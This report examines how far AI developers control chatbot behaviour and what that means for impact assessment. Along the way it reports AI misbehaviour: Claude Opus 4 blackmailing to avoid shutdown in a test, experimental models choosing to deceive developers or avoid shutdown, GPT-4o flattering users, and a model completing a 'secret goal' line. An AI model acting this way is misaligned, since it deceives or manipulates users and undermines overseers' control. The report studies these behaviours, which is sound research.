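# What AI developers can control about how their systems behave, and what that means for impact assessment

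## What an impact assessment asks and what a developer can control

An impact assessment is a documented process in which an organisation works out whom a system may affect, how, how likely and how serious the effects are, and what it will do about them. Governments have long required such documents for roads, dams and large uses of personal data. Organisations now write them for artificial intelligence too, but this format suits chatbots poorly. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words come next, and it composes most of its replies on the spot. The company behind it chooses the training data, the rewards that steer the training, the standing instructions and the product's features, but does not choose the replies themselves.

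One chatbot reply shows the difficulty. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports on a study of 16 people who had romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. One participant, a 21-year-old woman, used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. She described a scene in which her companion took her to a sort of playground. He told her, "You're the most important person in my life," and said he wanted to spend the rest of his time with her, which she took as a kind of proposal.

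Almost certainly nobody at the company wrote that sentence. Another user had created the character, basing it on a figure from a book the woman did not know. Several decisions may have contributed to the proposal: the training text included novels and love letters, later training made the model's replies engaging, the other user wrote the character's description, and the company allowed its characters to court people. The woman's own messages also played a part, since a language model continues whatever text it receives.

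Chen and Hiniker attribute such behaviour to design and point to companies that profit when users invest in the relationship. Their evidence is interviews, plus chat records from 13 of the 16 participants. It shows what the products said and how people interpreted it, but not whether developers instructed the products to behave this way or the behaviour was a by-product. Several participants were using general-purpose assistants that nobody sells as partners. One man said that his ChatGPT character started flirting before he had set up any romance. A woman who used Claude and Gemini traced the start of her relationship to an essay that the chatbot ended by thanking "my human partner".

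Sometimes a developer does write instructions for this kind of behavior. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a romantic character named Ani, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions behind Ani and several other characters. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* reproduces text that an X user posted in July 2025 as Ani's instructions, which cast the character as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend". That X user is the only source for the wording. If it is genuine, a declaration of love from Ani is close to what xAI told the character to do. The declaration could still read exactly like the one on Character.AI, so a transcript would not show whether the developer had asked for it.

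### The steps of an assessment

Several standards for AI impact assessment differ in detail but involve much the same work: describing the system and its purpose, identifying the people it may affect, estimating how likely and how severe the effects are, comparing the plan with alternatives, choosing measures to reduce the harm, and reviewing all of this after release. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, guidance from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy think tank, lists four steps that organisations typically take: starting the assessment, gathering information about the model and system, weighing risks and benefits, and finding and testing ways to manage the risks. It puts monitoring after release under a separate heading, and comparing alternatives is not one of the four steps. This omission matters for chatbots, because an assessment that never lists the alternatives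 cannot show which behaviours followed from a design choice. A design choice is a decision for which the developer had at least one workable alternative, including not releasing the system.

For a payroll system, most of this can be done by reading the specification. For the companion on Character.AI, every step requires predicting what the system will do. "A service for conversation with fictional characters" is accurate but leaves out the proposals. The list of affected people also depends on the system's behaviour. Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika, a companion app, as a friend for lonely people. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an early 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said that perhaps 40% of users wanted a romantic partner and that this had taken the company somewhat by surprise. An assessment based on the app she had in mind would have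 missed those users.

To estimate likelihood, an assessor needs to know how often the chatbot declares love, to which users, and after what kind of conversation. Severity ranges from mild amusement to death. Fortune (2026) reports a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Gemini, Google's general-purpose assistant, convinced his 36-year-old son to take his own life after the son had fallen in love with it. These are allegations, but an assessor cannot leave out such an outcome, and including it makes the estimate depend almost entirely on a probability that perhaps nobody has measured.

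The remaining steps require further predictions. Comparing the product with a less affectionate version means predicting how that version would behave, and it may not exist yet. Proposing a safeguard means predicting that it will work. Even a label reminding users that they are talking to a machine may not be enough, because a reply can disclose that it comes from a machine and still suggest a self with an inner life. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot reply which explained that happiness is not the same for "an AI like me" as for a human. Review assumes that the product is still the one that was assessed, but developers replace the models inside their products.

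The Future of Privacy Forum acknowledges part of the problem, naming three barriers to assessment: getting information from model developers and vendors, anticipating the relevant risks, and telling whether a measure has reduced a risk to an acceptable level. It recommends testing and oversight during deployment to address unpredictable behaviour. This is sensible, but it means some of the assessment happens when the people at risk are already using the product.

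### How a chatbot is made

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, quotes a woman who kept wondering whether her companion was "just being programmed" to love her or genuinely liked her. Many older chatbots were programmed in her sense, with somebody writing the behaviour down in advance. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that scripts and stored replies once made up 90% of Replika and generative models 10%. By early 2023 the generative share had reached 90%, and the product had become "much harder for us to control".

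A generative chatbot starts with pretraining. The developer (the organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model, or designs the product around it) collects a very large body of mostly human writing and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the values slightly to make the actual next token more probable, until the model can continue almost any kind of text. To produce a reply, the software draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, which is why the same question can get different answers. The developer decides what goes into the collection and what a filter takes out, but not what the model learns from each sentence.

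Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or a character. Developers usually begin with sample conversations that show the kind of reply they want. Then people or another model score or compare replies, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In an undated post on how it builds its companion, Replika describes using both methods on a modest scale. Its team put together several hundred sample answers on subjects such as racism and abuse and trained the model on them. It also used thumbs up and thumbs down from users in further training.

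The company begins each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The prompt can give the model a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid. Together with post-training, it shapes the persona, the character the user meets. On Character.AI, members of the public also write characters, so some of the instructions come from people outside the company.

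Ordinary software surrounds the model: a memory of earlier chats, a voice, an avatar, notifications, paid tiers, and filters on incoming and outgoing messages. Replika's post describes a classifier that sorts every message into safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. For self-harm messages, the app retrieves an answer from a staff-curated collection instead of letting the model compose one. Replika thus used conventional programming for the subject on which it least wanted an unpredictable answer.

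Deployment involves deciding who may use the product, from what age, and when to swap in a new model. The organisation that makes those decisions is the deployer. It may have trained the model itself, but often another company did, and then the deployer may know little about the data or rewards used in training. The user is the person in the conversation, and has more influence than the user of most software because every message becomes part of the text that the model continues. Tong (2023), in the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, writes that Iconiq, the company behind the chatbot Kuki, classed a quarter of the more than one billion messages it had received as sexual or romantic. Iconiq says it designed Kuki to deflect such advances.

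Even if a developer didn't plan a behaviour, knowingly letting it continue is a design choice. By Kuyda's account, users discovered for themselves what Replika's unfiltered models would do. Around 2018, the company first responded to erotic role-play by disallowing it, but relented after hearing from people who were disabled or bereaved. Artem Rodichev, who used to run AI at Replika, told Tong that the company embraced such content once it saw that this could raise subscriptions. Kuyda disputes that Replika lured anyone with promises of sex. Their disagreement about motive is hard to settle from outside, but it matters less because, even by Kuyda's account, the company knew about the behaviour and chose to allow it after trying a ban.

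### Four questions about control

Developers have direct control over some aspects of a system, where their decisions take effect as specified. For example, if a developer leaves out the memory feature, the product does not remember earlier chats. Developers have only partial control over most of what a model writes. They can make a behaviour more or less likely, but they can neither guarantee it nor rule it out. As a hypothetical example, if further training cut unwanted declarations of love from one reply in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, a service that sends ten million replies a day would still send about a hundred such declarations a day.

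"Control" covers four questions: whether the developer can set something, predict what the setting will lead to, verify afterwards what happened, and reverse the decision. This report separates them to sort evidence, and assessment standards do not have to use the same words. The separation is useful because the answers often differ. A system prompt, for instance, is easy to set, but its effects are hard to predict. Anyone with access can rewrite one in minutes, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* relays the observation that this is how one would change a bot's output very quickly "with no regard to what it would do to the rest of the system".

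A developer has nearly full control over whether a companion has a voice. The company can switch the feature on and confirm that it is there by looking at the product, though if a model generates the speech directly, the company has only partial control over the tone of a given sentence. The effect on people is harder to foresee or check. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study wanted to leave a companion app but went back because the avatars waved and moved their mouths as they talked. Whoever added the animation could not specify that he would return. Switching a feature off also doesn't undo its effects. Replika once removed the option to choose a profile picture, which Kuyda called a minor feature, and by her account users protested about as loudly as they later did when erotic role-play ended.

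A developer that wants a warmer chatbot can reward warmth in post-training, but the reward strictly favors replies that raters or users score as warm, and training will strengthen whatever those replies have in common. That may include kindness, but also sycophancy, which is agreement, flattery or validation at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Replika acknowledges that people upvote replies that agree with them, and that its model may then agree too much. Cheng and colleagues also note that the usual scoring methods do not assess whether a line that sounds friendly from a person is appropriate from a machine. For example, a chatbot might score well for saying "I've missed you" even if that is false.

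A developer can only partly verify the effects of making a model warmer. It can measure average warmth on a set of test conversations, but it will find side effects only if somebody thought to test for them. Reversing the change is also crude, because the developer has no simple way to remove only the warmth. It can go back to the earlier version of the model if it kept a copy, but it then loses every other improvement made since.

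Preventing claims of feeling is the hardest of the three because no setting turns them off. The developer can write a rule in the system prompt, train against such claims, or filter them out, and each method makes them rarer. But claims of feeling have no fixed form. A filter that catches "I love you" may miss a line in which the character's face lights up and she hugs the user, and a stricter filter may block a love scene in a short story that the user asked for. Testing also cannot prove that such claims never occur. If testers run 10,000 independent conversations and find none, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, using the standard 95% confidence bound of roughly three divided by the number of trials. At ten million conversations a day, that rate would produce 3,000 conversations with such claims daily. This calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble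 real ones.

A developer can immediately reverse a rule against claims of feeling by deleting it, but introducing such a rule after release can have effects on users that the developer cannot reverse. When Replika shut down erotic role-play in February 2023, a man who called himself married to his Replika told Tong that it had become "a shell of her former self". The company had changed what the chatbot would write from then on, but it could not undo three years of earlier messages or his attachment to whoever he thought had sent them.

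### Systems built to imitate people

Human-simulating systems, which are built to imitate a particular person, a group, or human traits in general, raise these questions more sharply. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term for much the same systems, those that mimic people's behaviour, work, abilities, likenesses or humanness. Replika began with Kuyda's wish to bring back a friend who had died, but the later product imitates human traits in general rather than a particular person.

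Olteanu and colleagues distinguish four parties involved in such systems: the target, whom the system imitates; the interactor, or user, who talks with it; the spectator, or onlooker, who watches; and the operator, who builds, deploys or runs it. The woman with the playground proposal was an onlooker before she was a user, because she found Character.AI through a TikTok video of a girl showing her chat with a bot. The target was fictional, so the assessor doesn't face the question of consent that a living target would raise. The operator is harder to identify, because the term covers the company that trained the model, the company that runs the service and arguably the stranger who wrote the character. Their powers differ so much that an assessor has to split the operator into developer and deployer before determining who could have prevented what.

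The definition depends on the developer's intention, which the developer controls. But a system can seem human without the developer intending it. Cheng and colleagues use "anthropomorphic" for output that people perceive as human-like, and they trace it either to design or to a by-product of how developers build and train a system. Their examples include chatbots that claimed to have eaten pizza, to have a child and to have fallen in love. ChatGPT is not a human-simulating system if its developer meant it as a general assistant, yet three of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had their romance with it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying models and the design features.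 An assessor who accepts this has to consider more than what the developer intended to build.

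## Human-like behaviour that comes from pretraining

A language model can write like a person with feelings and plans before its developer has tried to make it do so, because most pretraining text is people writing about themselves and each other. To continue a forum post well, a model has to infer the writer's opinions, mood and turns of phrase from the text so far. Continuing a story well takes more inference. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model, one that has only been pretrained, completing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A believable continuation has to reflect what each of them wants and that Linda doesn't know David wants the job.

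A developer can turn a pretrained model into a rough chatbot without further training. The developer writes the user's question as one line of a script, adds the label "Assistant" below it, and lets the model continue. The most likely continuation is what a helpful speaker would write at that point. Helpful speakers write "I think" and "I'm sorry to hear that", and they also announce plans, make promises and refuse requests, so the model produces the language of agency as well as the language of feeling. Marks and colleagues describe a version from 2021 in which researchers got an assistant this way by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The researchers still chose the samples and the two-speaker format, and that format makes the model more likely to write "I".

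In *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of first-person pronouns to design in older rule-based systems and to human-written training data in newer ones. They accept that some human-likeness may be inevitable in any dialogue system, but argue that conscious and unconscious design choices affect how human-like a system is.

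*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) treats a chatbot's whole exchange with a user as role-play. It separates the simulator, which is the model together with the software that draws words from it, from the simulacra, which are the characters it can generate. On this account, when a chatbot writes "I'm happy", the happiness belongs to a character, as jealousy belongs to Othello, and there is no truer speaker behind the character: "it is role-play all the way down." The output can still cause harm, and the paper concedes that the line between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the character can send emails or influence a user.

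### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing for Anthropic, which makes Claude, have made this older idea more definite. They claim that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional machines. On their view, the developer then uses post-training to refine one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely explain how the finished product behaves.

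Some of the evidence is behaviour that developers would have had no good reason to request. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

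Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward its expressions of distress or joy. Outsiders cannot check this, and post-training could still encourage these expressions indirectly, because Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and empathetic, and warmth could easily bring other emotional language with it. Another example is harder to explain by post-training. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its "secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to imagine a training reward that would favour mentioning them.

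Text about a character can also change how a model plays it. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit also behaves badly in unrelated ways. In their account, the training examples serve as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

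The remaining evidence comes from models' internal activity, which researchers can break into features, patterns that respond to particular concepts. Some features respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in ordinary human writing, and when researchers amplify them, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic too. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read emotion from base models as accurately as from versions trained to follow instructions. This is good evidence that models represent emotion before post-training. It is weaker evidence about models' claims to have feelings, since a model needs some representation of sadness just to follow a novel.

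Some model behaviour fits the theory poorly because few people would behave that way. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's limited ability to produce a human-like character. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is put down to limited ability, observing chatbots can never refute it. Experiments that change the training text are a better test.

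### What the persona may leave out

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant explains all of a model's behaviour. The model might resemble an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Or it might resemble a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Between these they place a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character to run. If a company trains a chatbot to maximise engagement, the model might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The product as a whole would then act to keep the user talking even though no character had that goal, and an assessor who examined only the persona's traits would miss this.

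One experiment by the company's researchers suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability exercise and a script for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped before the result, so the model had to complete the user's words. It chose the outcome that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The researchers think the Assistant's traits could be affecting other text, or the model itself could have preferences, but the result does not show which explanation is right.

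According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models can recognise their own writing and base models cannot, so this ability comes from later training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers change when it takes on a persona with a given attribute, such as a gender. Later training generally kept the direction of these effects but changed their size unevenly. In the open model OLMo-3, training on sample conversations strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but differences by gender shrank in all three tasks. A developer who knew the base model well could therefore have guessed the direction of most effects but not their eventual strength.

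The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that post-training can select for traits like helpfulness, but calls persona theory an incomplete account of present systems and a risky basis for controlling far more capable ones. Anthropic shares part of this worry, because post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the more of it a model receives, the less its behaviour may come from characters in the training text. By the end of that year, Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory's predictions getting worse, but they describe this as an intuition and give no measurement.

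### Cataloguing human-like replies

"Human-like" needs a more exact definition before anyone can measure or reduce it. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) identified 17 human-like behaviours in chatbot replies and sorted them into five groups. They drew 1,000 replies at random from WildChat, a public collection of a million logged ChatGPT conversations, and another 1,000 containing words such as "I", "you" and "we". They also wrote 100 prompts to draw out human-like answers and put them to several models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Two researchers coded the replies and settled disagreements by discussion.

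| Group | Behaviours | Example from a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating inner experience | Reasoning and judgement; references to thinking; references to a body; moral reasoning | "I think the prompt..." |
| Social and relational framing | Building connection; managing the conversation; etiquette and boundaries | "I apologize for the confusion" |
| Autonomy and agency | Making decisions; stating motives; claiming rights or limits | "I need to approach this with care" |
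| Identity | Awareness; personal style; presenting itself as a helper; talking about itself | "I also have my own style of interpretation." |
| Emotion | Enthusiasm; empathy; setting an emotional tone | "Glad you enjoyed it!" |

The catalogue is broad because Karami and colleagues coded the replies in a way they call "generous". For example, they counted "I see" in a reply about a blocked web request as a reference to having a body. Some of the prompts also asked for fiction. One told the model that it had just landed its dream job and asked it to describe the excitement, and the model wrote of firecrackers in its veins. This shows that the model could write the scene, but is weak evidence of how it talks when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. Karami and colleagues also give no frequencies, they chose half of the logged sample for its pronouns, and the models are several generations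 old. The catalogue is therefore more useful as a checklist for testers than as an estimate of how often today's chatbots behave in these ways.

Its most useful finding is that human-like language appeared in the same conversations as denials of having feelings or a personal name. The denials may add to the problem, since the catalogue lists "As an AI language model, I cannot promote or indulge" as a claim to autonomy. Abercrombie and colleagues had earlier found a similar mix in a chatbot's answer to a question about the feeling of sun on skin. The original answer included "I don't have personal experiences or emotions", followed by "I understand that many people enjoy" the warmth. Their rewrite began "Generative language models do not have a physical form" and attributed the remark about warmth to the training data. Because they wrote it by hand, it illustrates a less human-like answer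 but isn't evidence that a model would keep answering that way.

Karami and colleagues suspect that the politeness was designed and that the vivid descriptions of inner life came from human text. They conclude that such behaviour may be hard to change with simple policy fixes. But they studied only finished products. To separate what came from pretraining from what OpenAI added, they would have needed replies from the same models before post-training.

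### Choosing the training text

The most drastic change a developer can make to pretraining text is to replace the whole collection. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a conversational model with 13 billion adjustable values, pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several smaller models of this kind, including one with a cut-off of 1875. Text that old contains no chatbot transcripts and no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it does contain many books with first-person narrators. If the persona selection model is right, an assistant built from such text should still draw on human characters but not on modern machine ones.

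More often, a developer would filter a modern collection or add to it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both. The team trained models of 6.9 billion adjustable values on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text, and for another they used a blocklist to remove material about AI systems and sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus roughly 1% of synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

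The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so training on similar cases may account for some of the improvement. But on separate questions with no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs also cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AIs had no effect.

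Much of the benefit remained after post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Adding those examples lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a developer would have predicted from the stories' content. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier to train away.

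Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, against 13.2%). This matters for reversibility, because a developer can repeat a late stage without repeating all of pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for late changes. They inserted short reflections, written in the voice of a principled assistant, into about 10% of the training documents. Models that saw these from the start made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas than models that saw them only at the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a small model and 19 for a larger one. The two teams used different material and tests, so their results may not conflict, but developers still can't be sure that a late correction will be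 enough.

Minder and colleagues also found that the installed character did not always appear. Their models behaved better in the dilemmas only if the post-training conversations matched the persona from pretraining, and later training on chemistry text weakened the effect. When they rewrote the reflections in the third person, the model followed its written principles little better than one with no reflections. They tested this only on their smaller model. If the result holds more widely, developers may face a trade-off, because the "I" that makes an assistant seem human may also be what leads the model to associate good conduct with the assistant.

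At least one company already uses such methods on commercial models. In a test scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being taken offline. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports that training on documents about Claude's written principles and stories of admirable AIs improved behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like them, while demonstrations of good behaviour alone were often not enough. Although others wrote the science fiction, Anthropic chose the collection that contained it and now has evidence that adding other documents helps.

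### From "by default" to "cannot be removed"

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory for general readers, says that human-like behaviour is the default and that the company "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like", even if it tried. The same page says that Anthropic trains Claude to respond "warmly and empathetically", which adds to a tendency the company says it could not eliminate.

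The statement describes what one developer knows how to do, and it concerns the character as a whole. It leaves open whether Anthropic can make Claude claim fewer feelings. Marks and colleagues list four options, one of which is to train assistants to deny emotions and minimise emotional expression. They object that this might backfire, because the model could learn that the Assistant has feelings and is lying about them, and a character that lies about one thing may lie about others. This prediction comes from the theory and needs to be tested by experiment.

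The origin of a behaviour doesn't determine how hard it is to change. The misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' ordinary model were also a default, and adding about 1% more text to the training data removed most of them. This is a limited precedent for removing human-like behaviour, because the added text replaced one AI character with a better one, and both reasoned and made choices much as a person would. An assistant with no apparent character would be harder to produce, because human writing offers few examples to learn from. Filtering would also be harder. A blocklist can find stories about robots, but a filter for first-person expressions of feeling would presumably remove most fiction, letters and forum posts, along with much of what a model needs to understand its users.

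Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues measured how often their models claimed feelings, mentioned a body or spoke of a relationship. An experiment on human-likeness could use their design, training otherwise identical models on different text and counting the behaviours in Karami and colleagues' catalogue before and after the same post-training. It would also need to measure any loss of usefulness. The results would support the claim that a behaviour cannot be removed only if its rate stayed high under the strongest methods available, or fell only when the assistant stopped being useful. Researchers have already made chatbots sound less human in post-training, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. A product's scope also affects how human-like it seems. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study in which people judged 20 to 30% of the utterances from nine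 dialogue systems impossible for a machine to say truthfully, and only a strictly task-based system did not seem human-like to them.

"Removed" also needs a definition. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a model may show little of a persona under its ordinary instructions but a great deal when a system prompt requests it. The paper aims for a stricter standard, under which the persona is hard to bring out even on request. For a company selling a plain assistant to the public, it may be enough that the persona rarely appears under ordinary instructions. A company that lets customers write their own instructions also needs to know how often the persona appears on request, since a customer could bring back the lovesick companion with one paragraph of instructions.

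## How post-training changes behaviour, intended and unintended

Post-training uses both examples and rewards, and each can change more than the developer intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained first on example replies written by people or existing models, and then on its own replies, scored using several reward signals.

Training on examples, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, works much like pretraining, except that the text is a user's message followed by a good reply, and the model learns to predict the reply. The developer chooses every example but has only partial control over the model's behaviour, because no set of examples covers every message that users will send.

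Training with rewards helps when people can recognise a good reply more easily than they can write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from raters' comparisons to predict which of two replies they would prefer, and its scores then guide the chatbot's training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected replies.

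### What a reward does to probabilities

A developer who maximised the reward and nothing else would probably get a worse chatbot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training can then collapse onto a narrow set of replies that score well only because the reward model makes mistakes. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a starting model, usually the version that has just learned from examples. For a given prompt, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

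average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities π have moved from the starting probabilities π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard solution, in which the trained model's probability for a reply is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β):

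π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible reply. The starting model gives that reply with probability π₀(y | x), and the ideally trained model gives it with probability π*(y | x). The reward for the reply is r(x, y). β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. The exponential function is written exp. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

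At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total, so r − β log(π*/π₀) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging that condition gives the formula.

In an invented example, a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The starting model gives a candid answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. The main reward gives candour 1 point and flattery 0. The developer then adds a second reward from user feedback, with weight w, which gives flattery 1 point and candour 0. β is 0.5.

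| Weight w on user feedback | Candid answer: 0.8 × exp(1 / 0.5) | Flattering answer: 0.2 × exp(w / 0.5) | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.91 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 1 | 5.91 | 1.48 | 20% |
| 2 | 5.91 | 10.92 | 65% |

Without user feedback, training nearly eliminates flattery. When user feedback has a weight (w) of 1, the two rewards cancel, and the model flatters as often as it did before training. Flattery becomes more common than candour at a weight of about 1.7. At a weight of 2, the model flatters in about two answers out of three, although the developer has not changed the reward for candour. The rate also depends on the penalty, β. With w still at 2, the model would flatter in 93% of answers if β were 0.25 and in 40% if β were 1.

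A real developer can set w and β but doesn't know the starting probability of every reply or the score each would receive. If flattery began at 0.1% instead of 20%, a weight of 2 would raise it only to about 0.7%, so the same reward can change one model greatly and another very little. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) may describe a model that changed little. In its experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was rewarded for accepting wrong answers planted in the prompt. After 750 training steps, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy less well than before, but the change was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that earlier training had made the model resistant, based on three prompts sampled beforehand, in two of which the model corrected the planted answer. Three prompts are a tiny sample, and longer training might have overcome any resistance.

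Researchers can measure whether real rewards favour flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot draft several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of drafts grew, agreement with the mistake rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

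Developers can use this to predict the direction of a change before training. The prediction can still fail under strong optimisation pressure. Because the formula weights replies exponentially by reward, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones, even if corrections score better on average. The test also used factual questions with clear answers, and flattery is harder to identify in a reply to a business plan.

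Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the invented example with w at 2, that penalty is 1 point, and it returns flattery to 20%. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of w, so a larger β means more pressure.) The method needs software that detects agreement reliably, and a chatbot under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers have proved that their correction is the smallest one needed, but they have not tested it on a trained chatbot.

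### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, the company said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It also said that it had intended the update to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, but had focused too much on short-term feedback.

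The longer account of 2 May describes several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and then combined, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. The invented example shows how the primary signal can lose influence even if nobody reduces it. But OpenAI has not published the actual reward weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. To establish how much the thumbs data contributed, it would have to retrain the model without that signal and keep everything else the same, and its account reports no such experiment.

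Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially prone to this problem because the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this, but they conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophancy than ratings by independent people, since a user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply consistent with it.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests on the update using stored questions, which it calls offline evaluations. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. This result was less reassuring than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use, and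 the company had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. If those ratings rewarded flattery during training, they would reward it again in the test.

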